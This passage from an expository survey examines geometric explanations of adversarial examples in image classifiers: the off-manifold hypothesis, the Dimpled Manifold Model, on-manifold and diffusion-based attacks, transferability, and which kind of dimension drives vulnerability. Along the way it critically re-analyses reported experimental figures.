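An attack can also change an image's true label. Using a separate generator for each class helps prevent this, since a generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s. In supplementary experiments, Stutz and colleagues also trained one generator on all the classes together. They reduced the limit on each entry of ζ from 0.3 to 0.1, but some attacks still turned a digit into a different one. Training on these images with their original labels gave slightly lower accuracy than normal training.

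FONTS avoids the problems of an inaccurate generator, and its labels are certain because each image is generated from a known letter. But its images vary in only six ways within each typeface, and the classes never meet. Kindermans and Staats objected that Stutz et al. and Gilmer et al. had both assumed separate class manifolds. Even in MNIST, a 1 and a 7 can be indistinguishable. If the classes never meet, the manifold has no true boundary between them, so one cannot tell whether an error involves a borderline image or an obvious one.

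### Squiggles and recomputed labels

Squiggles, the dataset of curves that Kindermans and Staats created, has such a boundary, because a curve can come arbitrarily close to crossing itself. In the version they studied most, 1,200 numbers define each curve, but the image depends only on 100 points along it. Each point has two coordinates, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in an input space of 3,600. After every attack along the manifold, a program recomputed whether the curve crossed itself.

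Attacks along the manifold did far less damage than pixel attacks, but their sizes are measured in different units, so the two were not compared at equal length. However, the manifold attacker could use nine step sizes, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and the most damaging was only 0.075. Larger steps changed the true label more often and also tended to make the curve easier to classify.

The √(n/k) calculation applied earlier to the Robust Manifold Defense suggests that this network was less sensitive along the manifold than chance would predict. By chance, an attacker confined to 200 of 3,600 dimensions would need a perturbation about √18, or 4.2, times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. The pixel attack had an L2 limit of 0.15, so the confined attacker would need a length of about 0.64. Switching a single pixel from black to white already has a length of 1, so any step that visibly redraws the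 curve is longer than 0.64. The calculation also assumes that PGD searched the manifold well.

Kindermans and Staats also tried to bring the adversarial images onto the manifold by training with Gaussian noise, which they compared to inflating the manifold like a balloon. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel and a typical length of 4.8, far more than 0.15. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 percent. They concluded that the off-manifold hypothesis could explain 92 percent of the successful attacks. This conclusion is too strong, because noise in every direction would help against any nearby decision boundary, whatever its cause. However, when they split the attacks on the noise-trained network into two parts, most of the effect came from the off-manifold part.

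Doubling the width and height of the images adds pixels without adding any ways for the curves to vary. At 120 × 120 pixels, the network classified 99.59 percent of clean images correctly and at least 98.62 percent under attacks along the manifold, but it became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. This fits the argument about codimension, although larger images also make crossings easier to see. Noise training still helped, with 88.52 percent accuracy under an attack of length 0.30, which is the same change per pixel as 0.15 in the smaller images.

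### A study that found on-manifold attacks stronger

Xiao and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2022. They reported that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. One of their attacks searches the inputs of a learned generator, much as Stutz and colleagues did. The table compares it with the Squiggles results, for normally trained networks only:

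| Dataset | Model of the manifold | Limit on the generator's inputs | Accuracy under on-manifold attack | Limit on the pixels | Accuracy under pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | exact | most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% | 0.15 (L2) | 12.86% |
| MNIST | learned | 1 | 10.74% | 0.3 (L-infinity) | 3.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | learned | 0.1 | 3.41% | 8/255 (L-infinity) | 5.39% |
| ImageNet | learned | 0.02 | 0.26% | 4/255 (L-infinity) | 0.00% |

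The on-manifold attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and only by two percentage points. The pixel attack was stronger on MNIST and ImageNet, so these figures do not support the general claim about normally trained networks.

The gap was much larger for adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, such a network kept 50.18 percent accuracy under the pixel attack but only 8.51 percent under the on-manifold attack. Perturbation size probably accounts for much of this. Adversarial training covered changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, but the on-manifold attack had no pixel limit. Xiao and colleagues chose that attack's limits by looking at the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledged that these images can be far from the originals. The experiment therefore shows that resistance to small pixel changes does not protect a network against larger, more meaningful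 ones, but not that the network is more sensitive along the manifold for a perturbation of a given length.

They also compared attacks under equal L2 limits. For each class in CIFAR-10, they found the directions in which the images vary most and least. A normally trained network kept 12 percent accuracy when the attacker could use only the 500 directions of highest variance, 22 percent with the 500 of lowest variance, and 5.27 percent with all 3,072 directions. The first two subspaces have the same number of dimensions, so chance cannot explain the difference between them, and the network was more sensitive to the directions of high variance.

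But the top 500 directions can only loosely be called the manifold. Most estimates of k for CIFAR-10 are below 100, so at any given image, most directions in a 500-dimensional subspace would lead off the manifold. The test is good evidence against the idea that networks are most vulnerable in low-variance directions, as the tilting account would suggest. It is much weaker evidence against the off-manifold claim.

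The paper reports accuracies of 58.74 and 66.43 percent for an adversarially trained network and 1,000 directions. According to the text, the lower accuracy is for the bottom directions, which contradicts the paper's conclusion from these figures.

Their theory also points away from the main result. In their model, the data follow normal distributions with mean ±μ and covariance Σ, and the classifier outputs the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x. The inverse of Σ magnifies directions of low variance. If the data lie in a flat subspace, an ordinary attack can increase the loss without limit by leaving the subspace, while an attack that stays within it increases the loss by only a finite amount. The loss measures how improbable a point is under the model, so a large loss does not necessarily mean a wrong label.

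Most of the disagreement with the Squiggles study therefore comes from the different limits and from how each study defines the manifold. The amount of training data probably matters too. Kindermans and Staats had more than 1,000 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 provides. Based on Stutz and colleagues' results on generalisation, networks trained on CIFAR-10 should make many more errors on the true manifold.

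### Tests with diffusion models

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which produce more realistic images than VAE-GANs, but these images are not necessarily on the data manifold. The simplest of these attacks use the classifier's gradient to push the image towards a wrong label at each generation step. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found in *NatADiff* that this often just adds an ordinary adversarial perturbation to a generated image. The images generated with and without the push were almost identical, differing by a faint pattern like those PGD produces. Wang, Wang and colleagues similarly report in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* that existing attacks of this type drift off the manifold as small deviations accumulate.

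Collins and colleagues tried to produce errors more like those classifiers make on real photographs. They averaged the classifier's response over transformed copies of the image, which cancels much of the fine noise. They also steered the generator with a prompt naming both the true class and the wrong one, such as a burger and a banana. On ImageNet classes, 96.9 to 99.6 percent of the resulting images fooled the classifier under attack.

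These images also fooled other classifiers much more often than ordinary adversarial examples did. PGD perturbations made for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled that network 99.4 percent of the time. ViT-H, a large transformer, got 10.5 percent of the same images wrong, about its usual error rate on clean ones. When Collins and colleagues made images for ResNet-50 with a wrong class similar to the true one, ViT-H got 45.3 percent of them wrong. One would expect errors on the manifold to carry over like this, because different classifiers often fail on the same real photographs.

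Collins and colleagues compared their images with real photographs that classifiers get wrong, but the results were less conclusive. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics. For ResNet-50, when they chose the wrong class at random, the distance was 77.3 for their images and 92.4 for the simpler method's. When they chose a similar wrong class, which fooled other classifiers more often, their images did slightly worse than the simpler method's, at 95.9 compared with 92.7.

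The method also takes the true label from the prompt while deliberately adding features of another class, so some of the images may show that class well enough to make the classifier's answer reasonable. A program can settle such cases for Squiggles by recomputing the label, but not for a picture that is part burger and part banana.

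## The Dimpled Manifold Model and what it added (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021)

Shamir and colleagues proposed that the decision boundary of an ordinary trained network follows the data manifold closely, bending just far enough near each training example to leave it on the correct side. They called these shallow bends dimples, so the "dimpled manifold" of their title is the decision boundary, which has n − 1 dimensions in an n-dimensional input space. Later summaries sometimes attribute the dimples to something other than the decision boundary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) treats the model as a claim about the shape of the data manifold, and *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) refers to a "low dimensional dimple-manifold".

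The sheet of paper that illustrated boundary tilting can also illustrate this model, but with the cats and dogs mixed together. A rubber sheet lies almost against the paper, dipping just below each cat and rising just above each dog. The network labels everything above the rubber "cat" and everything below it "dog". An upright wall would have to wind between the animals, whereas the rubber needs only shallow dents. An attacker can turn a cat into a "dog" by pushing it a tiny distance down through the paper and the rubber.

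The model also predicts steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold. A trained network is usually very confident about its training images, but its output is zero at the boundary. If the boundary is very close to an image, the output must rise from zero to a high value over that short distance.

On this account, adversarial perturbations are small because the decision boundary is close to every image. They look like noise because they follow directions in which natural images do not vary, so they add nothing that resembles the target class. Adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples in that boundary.

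### What was new in 2021

The paper's related-work section credits earlier researchers with linking adversarial examples to the data manifold, but describes their evidence as limited. Some, such as Tanay and Griffin, had analysed only linear classifiers. Others, such as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, and Stutz and colleagues, had experimented on synthetic data or small datasets. Shamir's group added an account of how training shapes the boundary of a non-linear network, and measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs.

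The abstract of the paper's first version, from June 2021, stated that adversarial perturbations are "roughly perpendicular" to the data manifold. The revised abstract drops this phrase, gives more prominence to the two phases of training, and adds the claim about adversarial training and a comparison of on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations.

### Clinging and dimpling

In the first phase of training, which is usually fast, the decision boundary starts with a random orientation and moves close to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues called this clinging. In the slower second phase, the boundary develops dimples that put the training examples on the correct side.

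They looked for these phases in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They merged the ten classes into two by whether the label number was odd or even, which put planes and frogs in one class and cars and cats in the other. After each pass through the training data, they estimated the average distance from 100 random images to the boundary. The distance fell during the first few passes and then stayed about the same.

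This fits the model, but other accounts would predict the same drop. An untrained network often gives nearly every image the same label, so its boundary is far from most of them and has to come closer before it can separate the classes. The level stretch that followed also fits the model, which predicts that dimpling will hardly change the average distance. But it is not evidence of dimples, because the distance would also stay level if the boundary had simply stopped moving.

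### The network trained on wrong labels

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published a puzzling experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They perturbed each training image until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, and relabelled the images to match. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". Yet a second network trained only on these images classified many clean test images correctly.

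Ilyas's group explained this with "non-robust features", faint patterns that predict the class of a natural image but that a small perturbation can add or remove. A perturbed dog image contains the faint pattern of a cat, which the second network learns and then recognises in real cat images. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the group considered the alternative that adversarial examples exploit patterns with no value for classifying natural images. In that case, a network trained on such examples would learn to depend on those patterns and fail on the real dataset.

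Shamir and colleagues explained the result without such features. The adversarial copy of a cat lies just below the rubber sheet and is labeled "dog", while the adversarial copy of a dog lies just above it and is labeled "cat". The first network's boundary gives these same labels. If the second network learns roughly the same boundary, it will also classify the clean cats and dogs correctly.

However, the mislabelled images do not force the second network to learn that boundary. The images labelled "dog" are all below the paper and those labelled "cat" are all above it, so a flat boundary along the paper would separate them with a wider margin. Every clean image would then lie exactly on the boundary and have no reliable label. The model explains how the second network could succeed, and Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel claim only that it "might" in their abstract. The explanation based on non-robust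 features gives a reason to expect success, because clean images contain the same faint patterns.

### Artificial manifolds with exact dimensions

Shamir and colleagues first tested the direction of adversarial perturbations on manifolds they constructed. Each data point started as k = 128 numbers between 0 and 1, and its class depended on whether their average was below 0.5. A formula then turned the 128 numbers into n = 3,072 pixel values. One version was linear, and the other two bent the manifold by adding sine functions or polynomials.

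They trained fully connected networks on these points and took one PGD step from each of 100 new points. They divided the length of the step by the length of its on-manifold part. The ratio is 1 for a step along the manifold and grows as the step gets closer to perpendicular.

| Manifold | Network accuracy | Average ratio | Approximate on-manifold share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 | almost 100% |
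| Polynomial | 93% | 18.11 | 0.3% |
| Sine functions | 94% | 32.77 | 0.09% |
| Random direction | – | 4.9 | 4.2% |

On the two curved manifolds, the perturbations were much closer to perpendicular to the manifold than chance would predict. This is the paper's clearest evidence that perturbations tend to point off the manifold. Part of the effect may come from the formulas that define the manifolds, since a rapidly oscillating sine function stretches the manifold, so even a correct classifier would change slowly along it.

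The boundary was also very close to the data. In the sine experiment, the closest two data points were about 25 apart, but a perturbation about 0.5 long could take a point from at least 90 percent confidence in one class to at least 90 percent in the other. So these perturbations did not simply move points close to data from the other class, and the gradients were as steep as the Dimpled Manifold Model predicts.

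The results may not carry over to the convolutional networks that are usually used to classify photographs. Shamir's group used fully connected networks because neighbouring pixels in the artificial images have no special relationship. With convolutional networks, the ratio depended on the order of the pixels and was above 100 for some orders.

### Perturbations of digits and photographs

For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders. They encoded an image as k numbers, changed each number slightly in turn and recorded how the decoded image changed. These k changes span a flat approximation of the manifold near the image. Shamir and colleagues then made PGD perturbations under the L2 norm and calculated the same ratio.

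| Dataset | Measured ratio | Ratio for a random direction | Approximate on-manifold share | Share for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 3.3% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations pointed off the manifold more than random directions do, and the difference was small. The measured ratio corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees to the manifold, compared with 78 degrees for a random direction. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations pointed along the manifold more than random directions do. Shamir's group suggested that MNIST behaves like the linear experiment because a linear classifier can classify it well, but that would not explain the ImageNet result.

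They also applied the on-manifold part of the perturbation alone and measured how far it closed the gap between the network's scores for the original and wrong classes. It had only 8, 4 and 2 percent of the whole perturbation's effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, respectively. They took this as evidence that networks change their answers mainly because of the off-manifold part.

These low percentages add little information beyond the ratios. If a network is roughly linear over such short distances and the attack follows its gradient, each part of the perturbation contributes in proportion to its squared length. The shares in the table would then give effects of about 7, 3 and 3 percent, close to the measured effects.

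### Attacks confined to one set of directions

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the nearest errors lie off the manifold, because it searches on and off the manifold separately. Shamir and colleagues ran PGD in three ways: without restrictions, with every step projected onto the approximate manifold, and with every step projected away from it. The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example as a percentage of the unrestricted distance. The chance figures come from the calculation used earlier for the Robust Manifold Defense, which gives √(n/k) for on-manifold attacks and √(n/(n − k)) for off-manifold ones.

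| Dataset | On-manifold attack | By chance | Off-manifold attack | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 364% | 700% | 103% | 101% |
| CIFAR-10 | 623% | 490% | 101% | 102% |
| ImageNet | 570% | 648% | 102% | 101% |

The attack became several times harder without off-manifold movement, but hardly any harder without on-manifold movement. The boundary is therefore much closer in off-manifold directions, which fits the model. But a network with no preference for those directions would give a similar result. Again, only CIFAR-10 shows a stronger off-manifold tendency than expected by chance.

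A result close to chance is still a sign of a poor classifier. In the linear experiment, the network was sensitive almost entirely to directions in which the data varied, whereas the image classifiers spread their sensitivity over the input space almost as if they had not learned those directions.

The restricted attacks also produced very different images. On MNIST, the on-manifold attack added a loop at the top of a 7, making it look like a 9. The off-manifold attack on the same digit added cloudy noise around it. On CIFAR-10, an on-manifold attack coloured a plane and shortened its wings, making it more like a bird. On ImageNet, the changes were too small to see because they were spread over so many pixels.

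The change from a 7 to a 9 suggests that the on-manifold distances understate how far away real mistakes are. If the image now shows a 9, the network is right to change its label, and the nearest on-manifold error may be further away. This supports the Dimpled Manifold Model in a way that the ratios do not.

### Reconstructions further away than the attacks

The measurements on real images depend on the autoencoder finding the right manifold directions. Each flat approximation touches the autoencoder's surface at the reconstructed image, and Shamir and colleagues used the same directions at the original image. They justified this by saying the two images are very close.

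According to the paper's own appendix, the average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial examples were only about 0.30 from the original images, or 26 times closer. The appendix also gives mean squared errors, which should lead to the same distances when multiplied by n and square-rooted, assuming they are averages over pixel values between 0 and 1. They give much smaller ones:

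| Dataset | Stated distance to the reconstruction | Distance implied by the mean squared error | Distance to the adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.1 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.88 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet | 38.76 | 3.9 | 0.15 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the reconstruction is further from the image than the adversarial example is, whichever figure is right. On MNIST, this depends on which figure is right. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs are thus further from the autoencoder's surface than the perturbations are long. The surface may still have roughly the right orientation, but the experiments do not establish this.

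The ImageNet approximation is especially doubtful because the autoencoder had more dimensions than training images. Shamir's group used 3,584 dimensions and trained only on goldfish and white sharks, which have at most 2,600 training images in total, since ImageNet has no more than 1,300 per class. For CIFAR-10, they used 128 dimensions and trained only on planes and cars, which have 10,000 training images in total.

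### Objections and rival explanations

An earlier experiment by Ilyas's group challenges the model. They altered the training images to remove non-robust features, and ordinary training on the altered images produced a more robust network. *Discussion and Author Responses* concluded that adversarial examples cannot be attributed entirely to any particular part of standard training. The altered images still have 3,072 pixel values and probably vary in far fewer ways. If low-dimensional data and ordinary training were enough to make a decision boundary cling to the training images, it should have clung to these images too.

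The model could accommodate this result if the altered classes were easier to separate along the manifold. The linear experiment showed that a network may not need dimples when a simple on-manifold boundary works. But the model would then need an account of which datasets make the boundary cling to the manifold, and the original and altered images seem to differ in the features they contain.

Xiao and colleagues objected more generally that the off-manifold assumption "may not be a perfect hypothesis", because adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. This is a weak objection to the dimpled model, which allows for on-manifold adversarial examples at greater distances than off-manifold ones. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* lists the model alongside linearity, boundary tilting and non-robust features, and calls the cause of adversarial examples an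 open problem.

### A proof for flat data

Odelia Melamed, one of the model's three authors, later worked with Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi on a mathematical version. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, they studied data that lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace. As described earlier, training without weight decay leaves the weights perpendicular to this subspace at their random starting values. They proved that, with high probability, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient is at least

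√( (a/2) · (n − k)/n ),

where a is the share of hidden units that are active for the input. For n = 3,072, k = 128 and half the units active, this is about 0.49. A small perpendicular step of length t can then change the output by about 0.49t or more.

The formula confirms that low-dimensional data make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, but extra codimension makes little difference once k is small. Reducing k from 128 to 1 raises the bound by only about 2 percent.

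A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the output could level off before it changes sign. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved separately that a perpendicular perturbation can change the network's answer, and that its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/m′) · √( n/(n − k) ),

where N(x) is the network's output, m is the number of hidden units and m′ is the number of active units that push the output towards the other class. A single direction works for every point in the subspace, and the attacker moves one way along it for one class and the opposite way for the other. So the boundary passes on opposite sides of the two classes, much like the rubber sheet.

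The theorem applies only to extremely narrow networks. It requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²n), which for CIFAR-10 and k = 128 allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their proof technique. The constants are also large. If a quarter of the units are active and push towards the other class, the guaranteed perturbation length is about 46 times the network's output. A data point with 3,072 coordinates of size 1 has a length of only about 55, so the theorem is informative mainly when n is very large.

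Their experiments suggest that the mechanism also operates in cases the proof doesn't cover. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights increased the distance to adversarial examples for off-manifold and unrestricted attacks but hardly changed it for on-manifold attacks. This is good evidence that the nearest adversarial examples in that network came from what remained of the starting weights after training.

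This mechanism differs from the one in the 2021 model, in which the network learns to use the extra dimensions because dimples are an easy way to fit the training examples.

The proof is also compatible with the linear experiment of 2021, in which the adversarial steps stayed almost entirely on the manifold, because the theorem gives a minimum for the perpendicular gradient but no maximum for the on-manifold one. The classes in that experiment met at an average of 0.5, so training could make the network extremely sensitive along the manifold. The leftover perpendicular sensitivity would then be a very small part of the total.

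Photographs do not lie in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95 percent. The remaining variance lets training adjust weights in many more directions. On a curved manifold, a direction that is perpendicular at one image may run along the manifold at another, so the weights in that direction would not stay at their starting values. Melamed and colleagues left the extension to general manifolds as an open problem.

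### Adversarial examples that fool other networks

Shamir and colleagues could not explain why one network's adversarial examples often fool networks of different types and sizes, and they called this transfer the main remaining mystery. They hoped the answer lay in the shape of the image manifold, which is the same for all networks trained on the same kind of images.

Leftover starting weights cannot be the whole explanation. If they were, two networks with separate random starting weights would be sensitive in unrelated directions perpendicular to the manifold. In 2,944 off-manifold dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so a perturbation made for one network would have little effect on the other.

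A theory by Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), instead assumes that networks learn both the classes and the approximate shape of the manifold. For two classes A and B, their classifier multiplies two factors:

f(x) = [ (d(x,B) − d(x,A)) / (d(x,B) + d(x,A)) ] · [ (r − d(x,G)) / (r + d(x,G)) ].

Here d is distance, A and B are the regions the network has learned to associate with the two classes, and G is the learned shape of the manifold. The first factor is positive for points closer to A and negative for points closer to B. The second factor is positive within a distance r of G and negative farther away, so moving an image more than r off the learned manifold reverses its label.

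Chen and Liu proved that if the attacker's network and the target network have learned the same G and r, adversarial examples made from any image in the attacker's learned regions also fool the target. This holds even if the attacker's network mislabels some of those images, because the second factor reverses whatever label each network started with. The theorem offers an explanation for why inaccurate networks can still produce transferable attacks, as Nicolas Papernot's group observed.

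They also used curvature to explain why transfer often fails. Where a manifold folds back on itself, all the space near an image may be within r of some part of the manifold. An attacker with a limited perturbation then cannot move the image far enough from the manifold to reverse the label. But if r is small enough compared with the manifold's folds, every image has an off-manifold adversarial example.

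Random noise also leads off the manifold, so noise only slightly longer than r would almost always reverse the assumed classifier's label. Real networks, by contrast, tolerate random noise much longer than an adversarial perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. Chen and Liu proved that their classifiers can approximately reproduce the adversarial examples of any perfectly accurate classifier, but these classifiers may also have many that the original lacks. When they replaced the formula with ReLU networks that approximate it, they could prove only that the attack lowers the target's confidence.

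Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the boundaries of different networks tend to agree near the manifold and diverge away from it, so an attack that drifts off the manifold exploits peculiarities of the network it was made for. Their method tries to remove off-manifold noise at each step and searches for a better starting perturbation.

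They tested the method on ImageNet by using attacks made for ResNet-50 against 12 other networks. Over 16 combinations of attack methods, it raised the average success rate from 22.52 to 39.28 percent. For PGD alone, the rate rose from 15.24 to 28.59 percent with the full method and to 20.21 percent with only the noise-removal step.

The default noise-removal step resizes the image, which smooths out fine detail without using any model of the data manifold, so smoothing alone could explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues also tried diffusion models, which learn what natural images look like, and some of these raised the success rate by another four to five percentage points. This result supports their view somewhat better, as does the earlier finding by Collins and colleagues that adversarial images from a diffusion model transferred much better than PGD perturbations.

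## Which dimension matters: the inputs, the data or the network's own regions

Most explanations of adversarial examples blame high dimension in some way, but they don't all blame the same dimension. There are four candidates:

- **Input dimension (n).** In the linear explanation, the attacker adds up one tiny change per pixel value, so more pixels give a larger total.
- **Intrinsic dimension of the data (k).** When data vary in many ways, a point's neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance, so a small step can change which one is nearest.
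- **Codimension (n − k).** Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued that a higher codimension leaves more of the space around the data unconstrained.
- **Dimension of the region a network assigns to a class.** Salvatore and colleagues argue that this region fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it.

Because n is the sum of k and the codimension, an experiment that changes one of these three must change another. The accounts still make different predictions:

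| Change | Input dimension | Intrinsic dimension | Codimension | Network's regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add pixels that never vary | More vulnerable | No change | More vulnerable | Depends on how the network uses the new pixels |
| Add pixels of random noise | More vulnerable | More vulnerable | No change | Depends on how the network uses the new pixels |
| Keep the pixels, use more varied images | No change | More vulnerable | Slightly less vulnerable | Depends on the trained network |
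| Keep the data, train differently | No change | No change | No change | Less vulnerable if the regions lose dimensions |

Only the account based on the network's regions allows for differences between networks trained on the same data, and those differences are large. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack at 8/255 ranges from 0 percent for ordinary networks to about 75 percent for the most robust ones, even though all of them have the same n, k and codimension. These three quantities may make robustness harder to learn, but they cannot by themselves determine how vulnerable a network is.

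### Larger images

Adding pixels that never vary usually makes networks more vulnerable, as with the enlarged and bordered MNIST digits. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* reports that the effect persists under both ordinary and adversarial training but weakens with stronger regularisation. Together with the proof by Haldar and colleagues, these results are evidence that intrinsic dimension is not the only cause. They cannot separate the effect of input dimension from that of codimension, because each added constant pixel value raises both by one.

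Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used a dataset of vegetable seeds, one of food, and one of AI-generated pictures that the network has to match to the generator that made them. They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool each one on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest width to the largest, this figure fell about sixfold for the most robust food classifiers and more than twentyfold for the most robust classifiers of AI-generated pictures.

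The trend looks different when the perturbation is measured by its L2 length. The number of pixel values rises 39-fold between these widths, so smaller changes to each value can still add up to a longer perturbation. The L2 length rises from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the food classifiers, but falls from about 0.29 to 0.16 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the AI-generated pictures. Larger pictures also show finer detail, so k may not have stayed fixed.

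They also estimated how much of the input space each class occupies by fitting a box around at least 30,000 altered copies of its images. As the resolution rose, the volume of the boxes shrank at least exponentially with n. Theorems that assume widely spread data, such as the one Shafahi and colleagues proved, give no useful guarantee for classes this compact. The networks still became easier to fool per pixel, so those theorems probably don't explain why.

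### Neighbours at nearly equal distances

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied nearest-neighbour classifiers. Their attacker picks the m-th nearest neighbour of an input and moves the input straight towards it until it becomes the nearest. They proved that, with enough data, the attacker only has to cover slightly more than this fraction of the distance:

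1 − (2m)^(−2/k),

where k is the intrinsic dimension around the input. The theorem applies when the fraction is below one half. For the 100th neighbour, the fraction is 41 percent if k is 20, 10 percent if k is 100, and 1 percent if k is 1,000.

This happens because the number of neighbours grows quickly with distance. If k is 100, increasing the radius by less than 5 percent includes 100 times as many points. The 100th neighbour is therefore only slightly further away than the nearest one, and a short step is enough to reverse their order.

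Amsaleg and colleagues tested this on up to a billion points from normal distributions with 2 to 1,000 dimensions. The fraction fell as the dimension rose and as they added points. It also fell as the estimated local dimension rose for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, which they represented by features from deep networks. Many of these images needed a larger step than the formula gives, because the theorem holds only in the limit of very large datasets. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) later extended the analysis to search rankings and to attacks that push an input away from a target.

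This is weak evidence about adversarial examples for photographs. Most estimates of k for image datasets are below 100, and at k = 20 the attacker would have to move an image 41 percent of the way to another, which a person would notice. Also, a new nearest neighbour changes the label only if it belongs to another class. Amsaleg and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the trend holds for deep networks.

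### Attacks confined to random subspaces

In 2023, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues varied the number of dimensions the attacker could use while keeping the network and the data fixed. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, they confined PGD to a random subspace of dimension d, for example by letting it change only randomly chosen pixel values. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

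The success rate depended on d and the attack limit ε only through ε·d/n for L-infinity attacks and ε·√(d/n) for L2 attacks. An attacker who controls 1 percent of the pixel values therefore needs an L-infinity limit 100 times as large, or an L2 limit ten times as large, to succeed as often as one who controls them all.

A linear classifier follows the same rule. If its weight vector is w and its offset is b, the shortest L2 perturbation within a subspace that reaches the boundary has length

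|w·x + b| / ‖w_V‖,

where w_V is the part of w that lies in the subspace. For a random subspace, this gives the factor of about √(n/d) used earlier as the chance figure for attacks that stay on a manifold. Godfrey and colleagues showed that it works well for real networks.

They took the result as support for the linear explanation. The result does not show whether adversarial perturbations point along the data manifold or away from it, because a random subspace captures the same share of any direction on average. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) gave sufficient conditions for a low-dimensional subspace to contain adversarial examples.

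### Fifty directions around one photograph

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) counted how many separate directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed its label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions.

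The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. The perturbations became visible only beyond the 50th direction for an ordinary network, but at about the 20th for an adversarially trained one. Random directions within each 50-dimensional subspace usually met the boundary nearby as well. However, the reported distances leave out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid range of pixel values, which made up as much as 60 percent of the directions for the ordinary network.

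These results are hard to reconcile with small, isolated pockets of error. They also limit the linear explanation, because a strictly linear classifier with ten classes would run out of perpendicular directions after nine, one for each wrong class. The networks must therefore bend within these short distances. Training method affected the distances much more than network design or test accuracy did, which again suggests the dimension of the data is not decisive.

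The 50 directions in each subspace are a small part of the 3,072 input dimensions. If k for CIFAR-10 is at most 26, as the neighbour-distance method suggests, at least 24 dimensions of each subspace lie outside the tangent space. But the experiment did not estimate a manifold, and it does not show how many of the other 3,022 dimensions also lead to a nearby boundary.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the whole region that a network assigns to a class. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above a threshold p₀:

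PM(c) = { x : p(c | x) > p₀ }, with every pixel value of x between 0 and 1.

The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 0.9. The perceptual manifold for "cat" contains every input, photograph or not, that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

"Manifold" is a loose term here. If a network with continuous output gives an image a probability above 0.9, it does the same for every image close enough to that one. The set of images above this threshold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. Salvatore and colleagues instead estimated how widely and evenly a sample of the set spreads out.

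Each sample starts as a noise image, with every pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Gradient ascent then raises the probability of the chosen class, clipping pixel values to that range, and stops once the probability passes the threshold. They collected up to a million samples and estimated the dimension of the set in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

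d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, d is 50. If a few directions account for most of the variation, d is small even when the samples vary slightly in thousands of others.

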